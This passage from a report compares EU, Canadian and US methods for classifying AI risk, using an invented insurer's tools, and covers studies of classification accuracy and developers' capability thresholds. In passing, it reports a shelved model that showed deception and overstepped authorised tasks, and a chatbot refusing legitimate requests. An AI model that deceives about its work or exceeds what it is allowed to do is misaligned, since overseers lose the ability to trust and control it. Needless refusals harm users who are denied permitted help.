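- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging contradictions in it.
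- It compares completed decisions with past patterns, as when software looks for anomalies in a teacher's marking, and it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions that a benefits officer will need.

The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome goes beyond a preparatory task. A provider whose system meets none of the four conditions cannot claim an exception by arguing that the system poses little risk.

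None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The pricing tool does profile, because it predicts an applicant's medical costs from her history, so it stays high-risk even if an underwriter checks every premium.

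The insurer cannot avoid this by splitting the tool into parts. Under the draft, the provider must assess the components together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. That includes the part that copies diagnoses from doctors' letters into a form, even though it might look procedural on its own.

The welfare office's benefit tool is a harder case, but a cautious provider would treat it as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The provider might call the summaries preparatory, but a caseworker who reads only the summary will decide based on the facts it includes, and a remark about the applicant's reliability would probably be profiling.

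A provider that claims the exemption decides for itself whether its system qualifies. It must write down its reasons before launch, enter the system in an EU database and show the reasons to an authority on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept these duties.

### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and its duties depend on what the system does. Providers of systems that talk to people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect, except when the system helps with standard editing. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it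 and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The insurer's chatbot falls under this article. If it only explains what a policy covers and where to find a form, it is not high-risk. If the insurer lets it ask customers about their health and quote a personal premium, it becomes part of the pricing system, so it is high-risk and must also tell customers that it is not a person. This can happen without any change to the model, and the team that adds the feature may see it as a small improvement to customer service.

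The drafting assistant is in the lowest tier, apart from any duty to mark its output. Its tier, too, depends on its purpose. If the insurer adapted it to evaluate job applicants and draft their rejections, it would fall under the employment section of Annex III. Even for tools in the lowest tier, the Act requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, and data protection law still applies.

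### The timetable and the dispute over it

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The first eight bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| The ban on generating non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
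| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the change. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

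The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

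The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU only gave itself more time. That is largely correct for Annex III, where the amendment moved the date by sixteen months but left the insurance entry and the four exemption conditions as they were. It is less fair to the rest of the amendment, which narrowed the product route and added a ban. Whether the unchanged tiers are a fault depends on whether one shares Raposo's view that they were too strict. Someone who thought the tiers sound and only the standards missing would want this kind of delay, provided the standards arrive in time.

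The delay also gives the insurer a reason to hurry the launch of its pricing tool and later to put off a major repair. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so if the insurer launched in November 2027, it could avoid the new duties until it made such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefit tool, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

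### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government scores each system instead of looking up its purpose. The Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments, has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about a person. The board revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply. It has changed the rules several times, so a department should check the current version before relying on an old score.

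The assessment has roughly a hundred questions. Most add points for risk. They ask why the department wants to automate, how the algorithm works, what kind of decision it supports, where the data come from, and how serious and reversible the effects would be. The rest add points for mitigation, such as consulting the people affected, checking the data for bias and giving people a way to challenge a decision. The risk points make up the raw impact score, and the final score follows from a simple rule:

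- If the mitigation points come to less than 80% of the maximum, the final score equals the raw score.
- If they come to 80% or more, the final score is the raw score minus 15% of itself.

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the level.

| Level | Score | Likely effects | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
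| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision |

From Level II upwards, the department must also have a qualified expert review the system.

The directive does not bind a private insurer, and it covers only decisions, so the drafting assistant and probably the chatbot would fall outside it anyway. But a company can borrow the method. The following raw scores for the insurer's answers are invented to show the arithmetic.

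| Tool | Raw score | Level | Score with strong mitigation | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | 15% | I | 13% | I |
| Customer chatbot | 27% | II | 23% | I |
| Claims summariser | 54% | III | 46% | II |
| Pricing tool | 70% | III | 60% | III |

The deduction lowers the level only for systems near the bottom of their band. For example, it can move a system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from Level III to Level II. A department that reaches 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction, so it has a strong incentive to earn another point.

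The claims summariser shows a weakness in this design. At Level III a person must make the final decision, but strong mitigation lowers the tool to Level II, which has no such requirement. The insurer could therefore remove the handler, who may be its most useful safeguard, by giving good answers about data quality and consultation. The EU avoids this problem by classifying a system before counting its safeguards.

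A questionnaire has an advantage over a list because it can give a sensible result for a use that no legislator thought of, and the assessor can see which answers raised the score. But the points for each question and the 15% deduction are policy choices, and Kaminski's objection to such numbers applies to them too.

### The US test of effect

The US government has a shorter test for its own agencies, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. Under the memorandum, a use counts as "high-impact AI" when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment, access to important government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

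An agency therefore has to judge how much a decision depends on the AI's output and how important the decision is. To make this easier, OMB added a list of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use but must document why.

For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. It must also ask users and the public for feedback. OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to meet these requirements or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. This memorandum replaced a stricter version from March 2024, and OMB can replace it again without a vote in Congress, so agencies should confirm the current text.

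The test does not bind the insurer either, but two of the tools are easy to classify under it. The pricing tool is high-impact because it largely determines the terms on which someone can get insurance. The drafting assistant is not, because no decision is based on its text. The chatbot is probably not high-impact while it gives general information, but there is some doubt because the definition includes actions as well as decisions, and a customer might cancel an operation after a wrong answer about cover.

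The claims summariser's tier depends on whether its summary is the "principal basis" for a decision. It is if handlers read only the summary, perhaps because they are short of time, but not if they read the whole file and use the summary as an index. The insurer can find out which by checking how often handlers open the original documents before they decide, but not by reading the tool's instructions. A test of effect can therefore pick up risks that depend on working habits, but its result may change after launch even if the software doesn't.

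### Where the methods agree and disagree

The table puts the results side by side, with safeguards that would suit each tool. Some of them go beyond what the law requires.

| Tool | EU AI Act | Canadian score (invented) | US test | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Minimal risk; possible duty to mark output | Level I | Not high-impact | Limits on entering personal data; the sender checks the text |
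| Customer chatbot | Transparency duties | Level II, or I with strong mitigation | Probably not high-impact | Notice that it is AI; answers drawn from the policy; an easy way to reach a person |
| Claims summariser | Not high-risk | Level III, or II with strong mitigation | High-impact if handlers rely on it | Handlers read the original documents before refusing a claim; regular checks of summaries against files; reasons and an appeal |
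| Pricing tool | High-risk from 2 December 2027 | Level III | High-impact | Risk management and testing for bias before launch; an underwriter with power to change the price; an explanation and an appeal |

The methods give the same result for the drafting assistant and the pricing tool, and nearly the same result for the chatbot, but they differ on the claims summariser. Under the EU list, only its purpose matters, and managing claims is not a listed purpose. The Canadian questionnaire would count the medical data and the size of the possible loss. The result of the American test depends on how the claims handlers work.

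The methods would also classify motor insurance differently. If the insurer adapted its tool to price car cover, the tool would no longer fall in the EU's high-risk tier. It could still be high-impact under the American test, which covers access to insurance in general.

An insurer that followed only the EU list would comply with the Act and still have too few checks on the claims summariser. The simplest fix would be to apply all of the pricing tool's requirements to the summariser, but that would be expensive and might lead the insurer to abandon software that speeds up payment of most claims. The summariser does the most harm when it contributes to a wrongful refusal. The insurer can therefore let handlers approve routine claims from the summary but require them to read the original documents before refusing a claim. It would lose some money on claims it should not have paid, but it can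 estimate that loss by sampling approved claims.

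## How reliably people classify real systems

The insurer's four tools came with clear descriptions, which real systems often lack. If a company puts a tool in the wrong tier, the tool gets the wrong safeguards, however sensible the rules for that tier are. Nobody knows how often this happens. Most studies count how many systems fall into each tier or ask people how hard they found classifying them, and very few compare people's answers with correct ones.

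### How many systems fall into each tier

The largest count under the final AI Act is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). The institute, a German non-profit, collected 2,451 uses of AI that 628 German startups described on their websites and in product material. Five language models classified each use by vote, and two human reviewers checked the results. The reviewers could not place 69 of the startups. The table shows the other 559, and separately the 111 startups that build generative AI. A startup with both high-risk and transparency duties counts as high-risk.

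| Tier | All startups | Generative AI startups |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk | 142 (25.4%) | 14 (12.6%) |
| Transparency duties | 147 (26.3%) | 66 (59.5%) |
| Low-risk | 270 (48.3%) | 31 (27.9%) |

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The institute concludes that this estimate does not hold for German startups, but the Commission counted applications, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest use. The average startup had about four uses. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and randomly distributed, a company with four uses would have about a 25% chance of having at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25). The institute's result is therefore compatible with the Commission's range. High-risk uses probably cluster, since a company with one medical product is likely to have others, so the true share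 of uses may well be above 7%.

The 25.4% may also be too high under current law. The reviewers did not consider whether any startup could use the exemption for minor tasks in Article 6(3). They expected the 2026 amendment to change only the dates, but the final text also narrowed the product route into the high-risk tier.

Generative AI startups were half as likely as the whole group to be high-risk, and most had transparency duties. The 31 in the lowest tier are a little surprising, because a system that generates text or images normally has to mark its output.

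An older study can be compared more closely with the Commission's estimate because it counted systems. For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the related appliedAI initiative classified 106 systems from ordinary business functions under the drafts of the Act. It found 18% high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear, plus one system that might be banned. The high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. The unclear share was only 11% in the 2026 study, but the law, sample and method had all changed, so the drop doesn't prove that the rules became clearer.

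### Missing facts and vague terms

Many of the 69 startups that the institute's reviewers could not classify had left out a fact needed to determine their risk tier. One sold software that tracks people's movements in ordinary video, for sports clubs and clinics, and its website did not make clear whether the software could also identify them. Another offered an agent that scans the world's news, and the reviewers could not tell whether it wrote new text or only found articles. The tier can also depend on how a system is used. Software that predicts breakdowns may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine, which can count as critical infrastructure. A tool that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may be low-risk but could easily become high-risk if it starts using the characteristics of individual employees.

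The vendor could confirm whether the video software can identify people, but could not settle what counts as a "safety component", which was one of the main sources of doubt in the 2023 study. Maintenance software often runs separately from the machine it monitors, so the people classifying it could not tell whether it counted as a component at all. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) attributes such difficulties to criteria that are often abstract and therefore leave part of the risk assessment to the provider or deployer.

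Experts also disagree when both problems occur together. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two open-source systems. All five called a tool that ranks job applicants high-risk. The other system marks out structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics, which might make it a form of biometric categorisation. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had picked this system because its tier was contestable, so the split is weak evidence about ordinary cases. The documentation of both systems was also thin. The researchers' software looked for 44 facts that bear on the tier, and could not fill in 38 of them for the hiring tool and 39 for the medical one.

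### People with a questionnaire

Inside a company, engineers or product managers often classify the systems. Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool that turns the Act's rules into a series of questions. At one company with over 100,000 employees, 78 of them used it to classify systems they knew. The researchers watched 11 of these participants by video call and recorded the clicks of the other 67.

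Several of the 11 answered the question about banned practices incorrectly because they considered how someone might misuse their system, when the question was about its intended use. By that reasoning, the insurer's drafting assistant could be prohibited, since someone could use it to write manipulative letters. The researchers partly blame the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and their effects more than types of system.

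Of the 67 participants who worked alone, 21 said they had trouble with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question of whether another EU product law requires an outside body to assess the system. Answering it requires knowing the scope and procedures of about 20 laws, which is a lot to expect of a software developer.

Schnitzer and colleagues did not check the 67 classifications against a legally correct answer, so the count of 21 people is not an error rate. A person can struggle with a question and still get it right, or misread it without noticing any difficulty. Unnoticed misreadings are more worrying, because someone who sees no problem will not ask for help.

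Hanif, Constantino and colleagues measured accuracy in a smaller experiment, *Tough Decisions?* (2023). They gave eight short cases to 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one. Each person classified four cases using only their own reading of the draft Act, then four with a decision tree. Four of the cases, such as a spam filter, were obvious because the draft itself dealt with them.

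| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on obvious cases, everyone | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Correct on obvious cases, legal background | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Correct on obvious cases, technical background | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Agreement on obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.)

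Accuracy on the obvious cases improved only slightly with the tree, from 21 correct answers out of 32 to 23, with one of the extra correct answers coming from the lawyers and one from the others. Practice could explain the gain, since everyone used the tree in the second round. Even with the tree, people with legal training got more than a fifth of the obvious cases wrong. On the hard cases, which included a device that plays sounds to keep a tired lorry driver on the road, agreement fell almost to chance. The experiment was small and used a draft that lawmakers later changed, so its percentages should not be applied to today's compliance teams.

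### Classification by software

A company with hundreds of AI uses will want software to do the first sorting. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study, the five-model vote matched the reviewers' final label for 501 of 559 startups, or 89.6%. In 55 of the 58 mismatches, the models labeled a startup high-risk and the reviewers moved it to a lower tier, which was low-risk in 49 cases. The models did not miss any startup that the reviewers labeled high-risk.

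That would be an excellent record for a first screen, which should raise false alarms rather than miss dangerous uses. But the reviewers saw the models' label before they decided, and they may have questioned an alarming label more closely than a reassuring one. A high-risk use that both the models and the reviewers overlooked would count as a correct answer in the study.

The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* of Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) avoids this problem by fixing the labels in advance. The researchers had a language model invent 339 systems to fit the risk tiers, then tested a small model that could look up articles of the Act.

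| Tier | Systems | Share of the tier's systems found | Share of the model's labels that were right | F1 score (combines both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited risk | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal risk | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The model correctly classified only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems, and it appears from the figures to have labelled more than 50 of the rest limited-risk. The labels may explain part of the confusion, because Davvetas and colleagues based the limited tier on both the transparency duties in Article 50 and the data rules in Article 10, which the Act imposes on high-risk systems. The high scores for the top risk tiers probably overstate the model's accuracy. One prohibited system, for example, is described as a platform that uses hidden audio to influence shoppers without their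 conscious awareness, and no vendor would describe a product that way.

Newer models know the Act well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked eight assistants 110 questions about it, and the best answered about 90% fully correctly. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 with a simple document search did almost as well as the best specialist product. The assistants failed most often on two questions about Annex III. One was whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The answer key required a clear no, and most of the assistants' answers were marked wrong for hedging, typically with "not necessarily". But "not necessarily" is the better answer, because a system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever its task.

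Establishing the facts about a system is harder for software than reproducing the law. An assistant can quote Article 6 perfectly and still lack information about whether the insurer's claims handlers open the original documents.

### Who pays for a wrong tier

When a company puts a use in too low a tier, the harm usually falls on the people affected by that use rather than the company. If the welfare office treated its benefit tool as low-risk and dropped the caseworkers' checks, applicants would bear the extra harm. The office might later face appeals or a fine, but only if somebody discovered the mistake.

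Putting a system in too high a tier costs the company money. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to make one high-risk product comply. The median startup in each of the appliedAI Institute for Europe's tiers had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, so a needless high-risk label could use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of that. At that price, the appliance retailer would probably drop its chatbot, and its customers would go back to waiting on the phone. Over-classification also takes reviewers' time away from the uses that need it.

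The evidence is mixed on whether people more often overstate or understate a system's risk. The 2023 appliedAI study assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk label, and vendors had told its researchers that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might be high-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found an incentive to choose a lower-risk label. It surveyed 70 public bodies with 433 AI systems, most of which the bodies had classified as minimal risk. For more than half of the systems, the bodies had not weighed the opportunities against the risks. The court's slides (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024) quote one body that had put simple or purely internal AI in the minimal tier and advanced text and image processing in the limited tier, although how advanced a technology is indicates little about the harm it could do. The body expected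 to have to reclassify some systems.

Both findings can be true, because a company that has not yet bought a system can avoid the risk by deciding not to buy it, while an agency that already relies on one has a reason to call it harmless. Neither study measured how many labels were wrong.

American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop noted substantial variation in how many uses each agency disclosed as "high-impact". Some variation is expected, because a health department and a space agency do different work. The labels alone don't show whether agencies also apply the test differently. To find that out, someone would have to ask them to classify the same cases.

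### What helps people classify

The easiest way to improve classification is to have people describe the system before they consult the Act, much as the insurer did with its four tools. Participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose and setting, and the researchers recommend starting with such a description. It would have resolved many of the cases that the appliedAI reviewers gave up on.

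The 67 unobserved users opened worked examples and plain definitions more often than any other help. The text of the law was the least useful. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore want an official catalogue of classified systems that gives the reasons for each step. The Commission's draft guidelines now include many examples, but a company will still need its own for products those examples don't cover.

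Only six of the 67 opened the contact details of an expert, yet users rated having an expert contact as the most helpful form of support. A company can probably manage with a few experts if it sends them the doubtful cases. It should not rely on employees to identify those cases themselves, because the people who confused misuse with intended use may not have felt unsure. Two people could each classify every consequential use before seeing the other's answer or the software's, and pass any disagreement to the expert. No study here tested that arrangement, but it would avoid the weakness in the appliedAI review.

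Participants also liked being able to record why they had chosen an answer. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit, since its decision tree helped people justify decisions they had made by intuition. People can write fluent justifications for wrong answers, but a recorded reason can be checked by someone else. If the insurer records "not high-risk: handles claims, does not set prices", a colleague can challenge the reasoning, and the insurer can find the entry if the Commission changes its position on claims software in the final guidelines.

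## General-purpose models and agents, which have no single use

The insurer can write "handles claims, does not set prices" beside its claims summariser because that tool was built for one job. Suppose the insurer also buys a general chatbot for its 2,000 office staff. In one morning, a secretary asks it to write a retirement card, a personnel officer pastes in forty CVs and asks for the best five, and an underwriter asks what premium to charge a health insurance applicant with diabetes. The retirement card belongs in the lowest tier of the EU AI Act, while ranking job applicants and pricing health cover are both on its high-risk list. All three employees use the same software under the same contract, and the vendor may never learn what they asked.

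No single risk tier suits a general-purpose product. If the insurer classifies it by its most common use, the forty applicants get only the safeguards meant for writing a greeting card, while classifying it by the worst use anyone can think of makes the secretary wait for a bias test. The European Commission responds to this problem by holding vendors to the way they present their products. Developers have added a separate scale that grades the model itself by its capabilities.

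### What a general chatbot is for

Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. The provider of a benefit tool can describe that use in a sentence, but the provider of a general chatbot may write "any task" or not specify a use.

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as including high-risk uses if the provider's documents present the system as broadly useful and do not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. The whole system is then high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as CV ranking is for almost any chatbot that can read a document. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or product positioning promote that use. Three invented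 vendors show how the test would work.

| | Terms of service | Marketing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | No mention of high-risk uses | "For every team and every task" | High-risk |
| Vendor B | No ranking of job applicants | A recruiter explains how she shortlists with it | High-risk |
| Vendor C | Every high-risk use excluded by name | Only drafting, translation and search; the same exclusions appear | Not high-risk on this ground |

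The vendor's wording also affects the customer. Under the Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside a system's intended purpose. When the personnel officer ranks CVs with Vendor A's chatbot, she is using it for its deemed purpose, and the insurer probably remains a deployer. If she does the same with Vendor C's, the insurer has given the system a new, high-risk purpose and may take on a provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when that happens.

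DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the Act, which ties the purpose to what the provider intends. But the law firm recognises that the draft creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and it expects that presumption to be hard to rebut, since many vendors advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions. In *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, Borak (2026) reports business groups' objection that the draft could put too many systems, including general-purpose AI, in the high-risk tier.

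The presumption handles Vendor B well, since Vendor B wants to sell to recruiters without taking on the duties that follow. It handles Vendor A less well, because Vendor A would have to manage the risks of dozens of high-risk uses in settings it has never seen. Vendor A's easiest way to avoid this is to copy Vendor C's exclusions into all its brochures. The personnel officer could then keep pasting in CVs, because the test concerns how the provider describes the system and does not expressly require the chatbot to refuse. A vendor that made its chatbot decline such requests would have a stronger case, but the chatbot would also block some legitimate requests. It might, for example, refuse a careers adviser who asks which of a student's three draft CVs is best.

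The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Vendors have until December 2027, when the duties for listed high-risk uses begin, but they are writing their marketing and contracts now. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* calls the draft the best available guide to how authorities will act.

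### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU has also classified one general chatbot by the size of its audience. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services and the content they carry. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) puts the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million, by OpenAI's own figures.

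OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections, fundamental rights and users' mental well-being. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

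The Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service that counts as a search engine because it responds to queries, including by searching the web. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) explains that this classification leaves much of ChatGPT's conversation with users outside the law. If a voter asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, the answer should fall under the law, but later replies about whom to vote for may not, even though they could easily contain misinformation.

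The other available label was "platform", which covers social networks and marketplaces. Platform law protects companies from liability for material their users upload. Stan argues that applying the label to a chatbot would have implied that the model's output was someone else's content. The Commission had good reason to avoid that, but the distinction it drew will be hard to maintain. A chatbot is more likely to affect someone's mental well-being through months of conversation than by looking up an address, so OpenAI can hardly assess that risk without considering the conversations.

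Audience size is a sensible trigger for rules on harms that build up across millions of people. Such a trigger does not protect the forty job applicants, whose chances would be the same if the personnel officer had used a chatbot with only a thousand customers.

### Grading models by what they can do

According to European Parliament Research, the AI Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Act measures capability partly by the amount of computation used in training. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model belongs in the class with the strictest requirements if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is easy to check but is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone grow a virus.

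Developers' own safety frameworks try to measure such abilities directly. A typical framework works as follows.

1. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping people to make biological weapons.
2. It sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of that ability at which it must add safeguards or hold back release.
3. It tests each new model with exam questions, practical tasks and sometimes experiments on people.
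4. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards it has chosen for that level, such as filters on requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights.
5. If those safeguards are not ready, it delays the release.

This avoids the problem of unknown uses, because the developer can complete every step before it has any customers. But it depends heavily on the developer's willingness to act on a result that costs it money. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models therefore addresses who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles that a provider must assign and describe in its framework: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. The people in these roles must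 also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, for example, testers could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

The roles are all inside the company that wants to sell the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including the results of providers' tests. This demand is fair because, although an outsider can see from an insurer's brochure that it promotes CV ranking, no brochure would let them check how a model performed in a biology test.

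### What a biology threshold measures

The risk a general-purpose model poses can be hard to judge, as research in biology shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot of that generation could turn an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker. However, a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, so the models may still have helped the novices to some degree.

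Anthropic nevertheless treated a later model as dangerous enough for extra precautions. Its lower threshold covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and its higher one covers help with novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as reaching the lower threshold. This does not conflict with the trial's result, because Opus 5.5 came out about a year after the models in the trial, a long time in this field. The trial also measured an average effect on novices, whereas a developer setting safeguards has to consider the unusual user who already has some training and, with a model's help, gets past the one step that was stopping him.

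Trials with people will always lag behind the latest models, because researchers have to recruit volunteers, teach them laboratory safety, wait for cells to grow and analyse the results. Tests that a computer can mark are quicker but are weaker evidence of what happens at a laboratory bench. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If he is right, a developer needs to prepare safeguards for the next threshold while its models still test below it.

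### What model-level measures cost

A measure applied to a model affects everyone who uses the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

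Those figures suggest that the measure sacrificed little but was also fairly weak, since a model that scores 81% is still far more useful to a hacker than its predecessor was. They do not show what legitimate users lost, such as security engineers, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers to find holes in their own companies' networks. Still, Moonshot had few alternatives. It made the weights public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and a developer cannot filter what other people's copies produce.

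Withholding a model is the most drastic measure. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore shelved the model because of how it behaved, which a scale of dangerous abilities alone would not have captured. A model that lies about its work may be unfit for release even if its abilities are modest, and good safeguards may make a very capable model acceptable.

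On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

Withholding a release also keeps the model from the welfare office, which might have made fewer mistakes with it, and from the appliance retailer. But customers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the new model's improvements, and only during the delay. OpenAI's customers did not wait long, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. A short delay may also have little benefit. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay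 would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate does not cover the release pause, whose value depends on how much better the filters become.

### Governing models or governing uses

These burdens are harder to accept because people disagree about whether the model is the right place to act. The Knight essay does not settle the dispute, but it finds many of the criticisms of model-centred rules convincing. It warns that reducing the hazard in each component need not reduce harm. It says developers tend to imagine a dangerous ability, trace how it might lead to harm, and then work on the ability. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back, because harm arises from how models, people and institutions interact.

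The essay gives the example of people who have come to harm after long exchanges with chatbots. Developers had built guardrails against forbidden content, but users held much longer conversations than the developers had anticipated, and safety training becomes less effective in conversations of that length. The essay also cites car makers, who must allow for the "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. By that standard, Vendor C's careful exclusions would not be enough, since everyone knows that personnel officers will paste in CVs.

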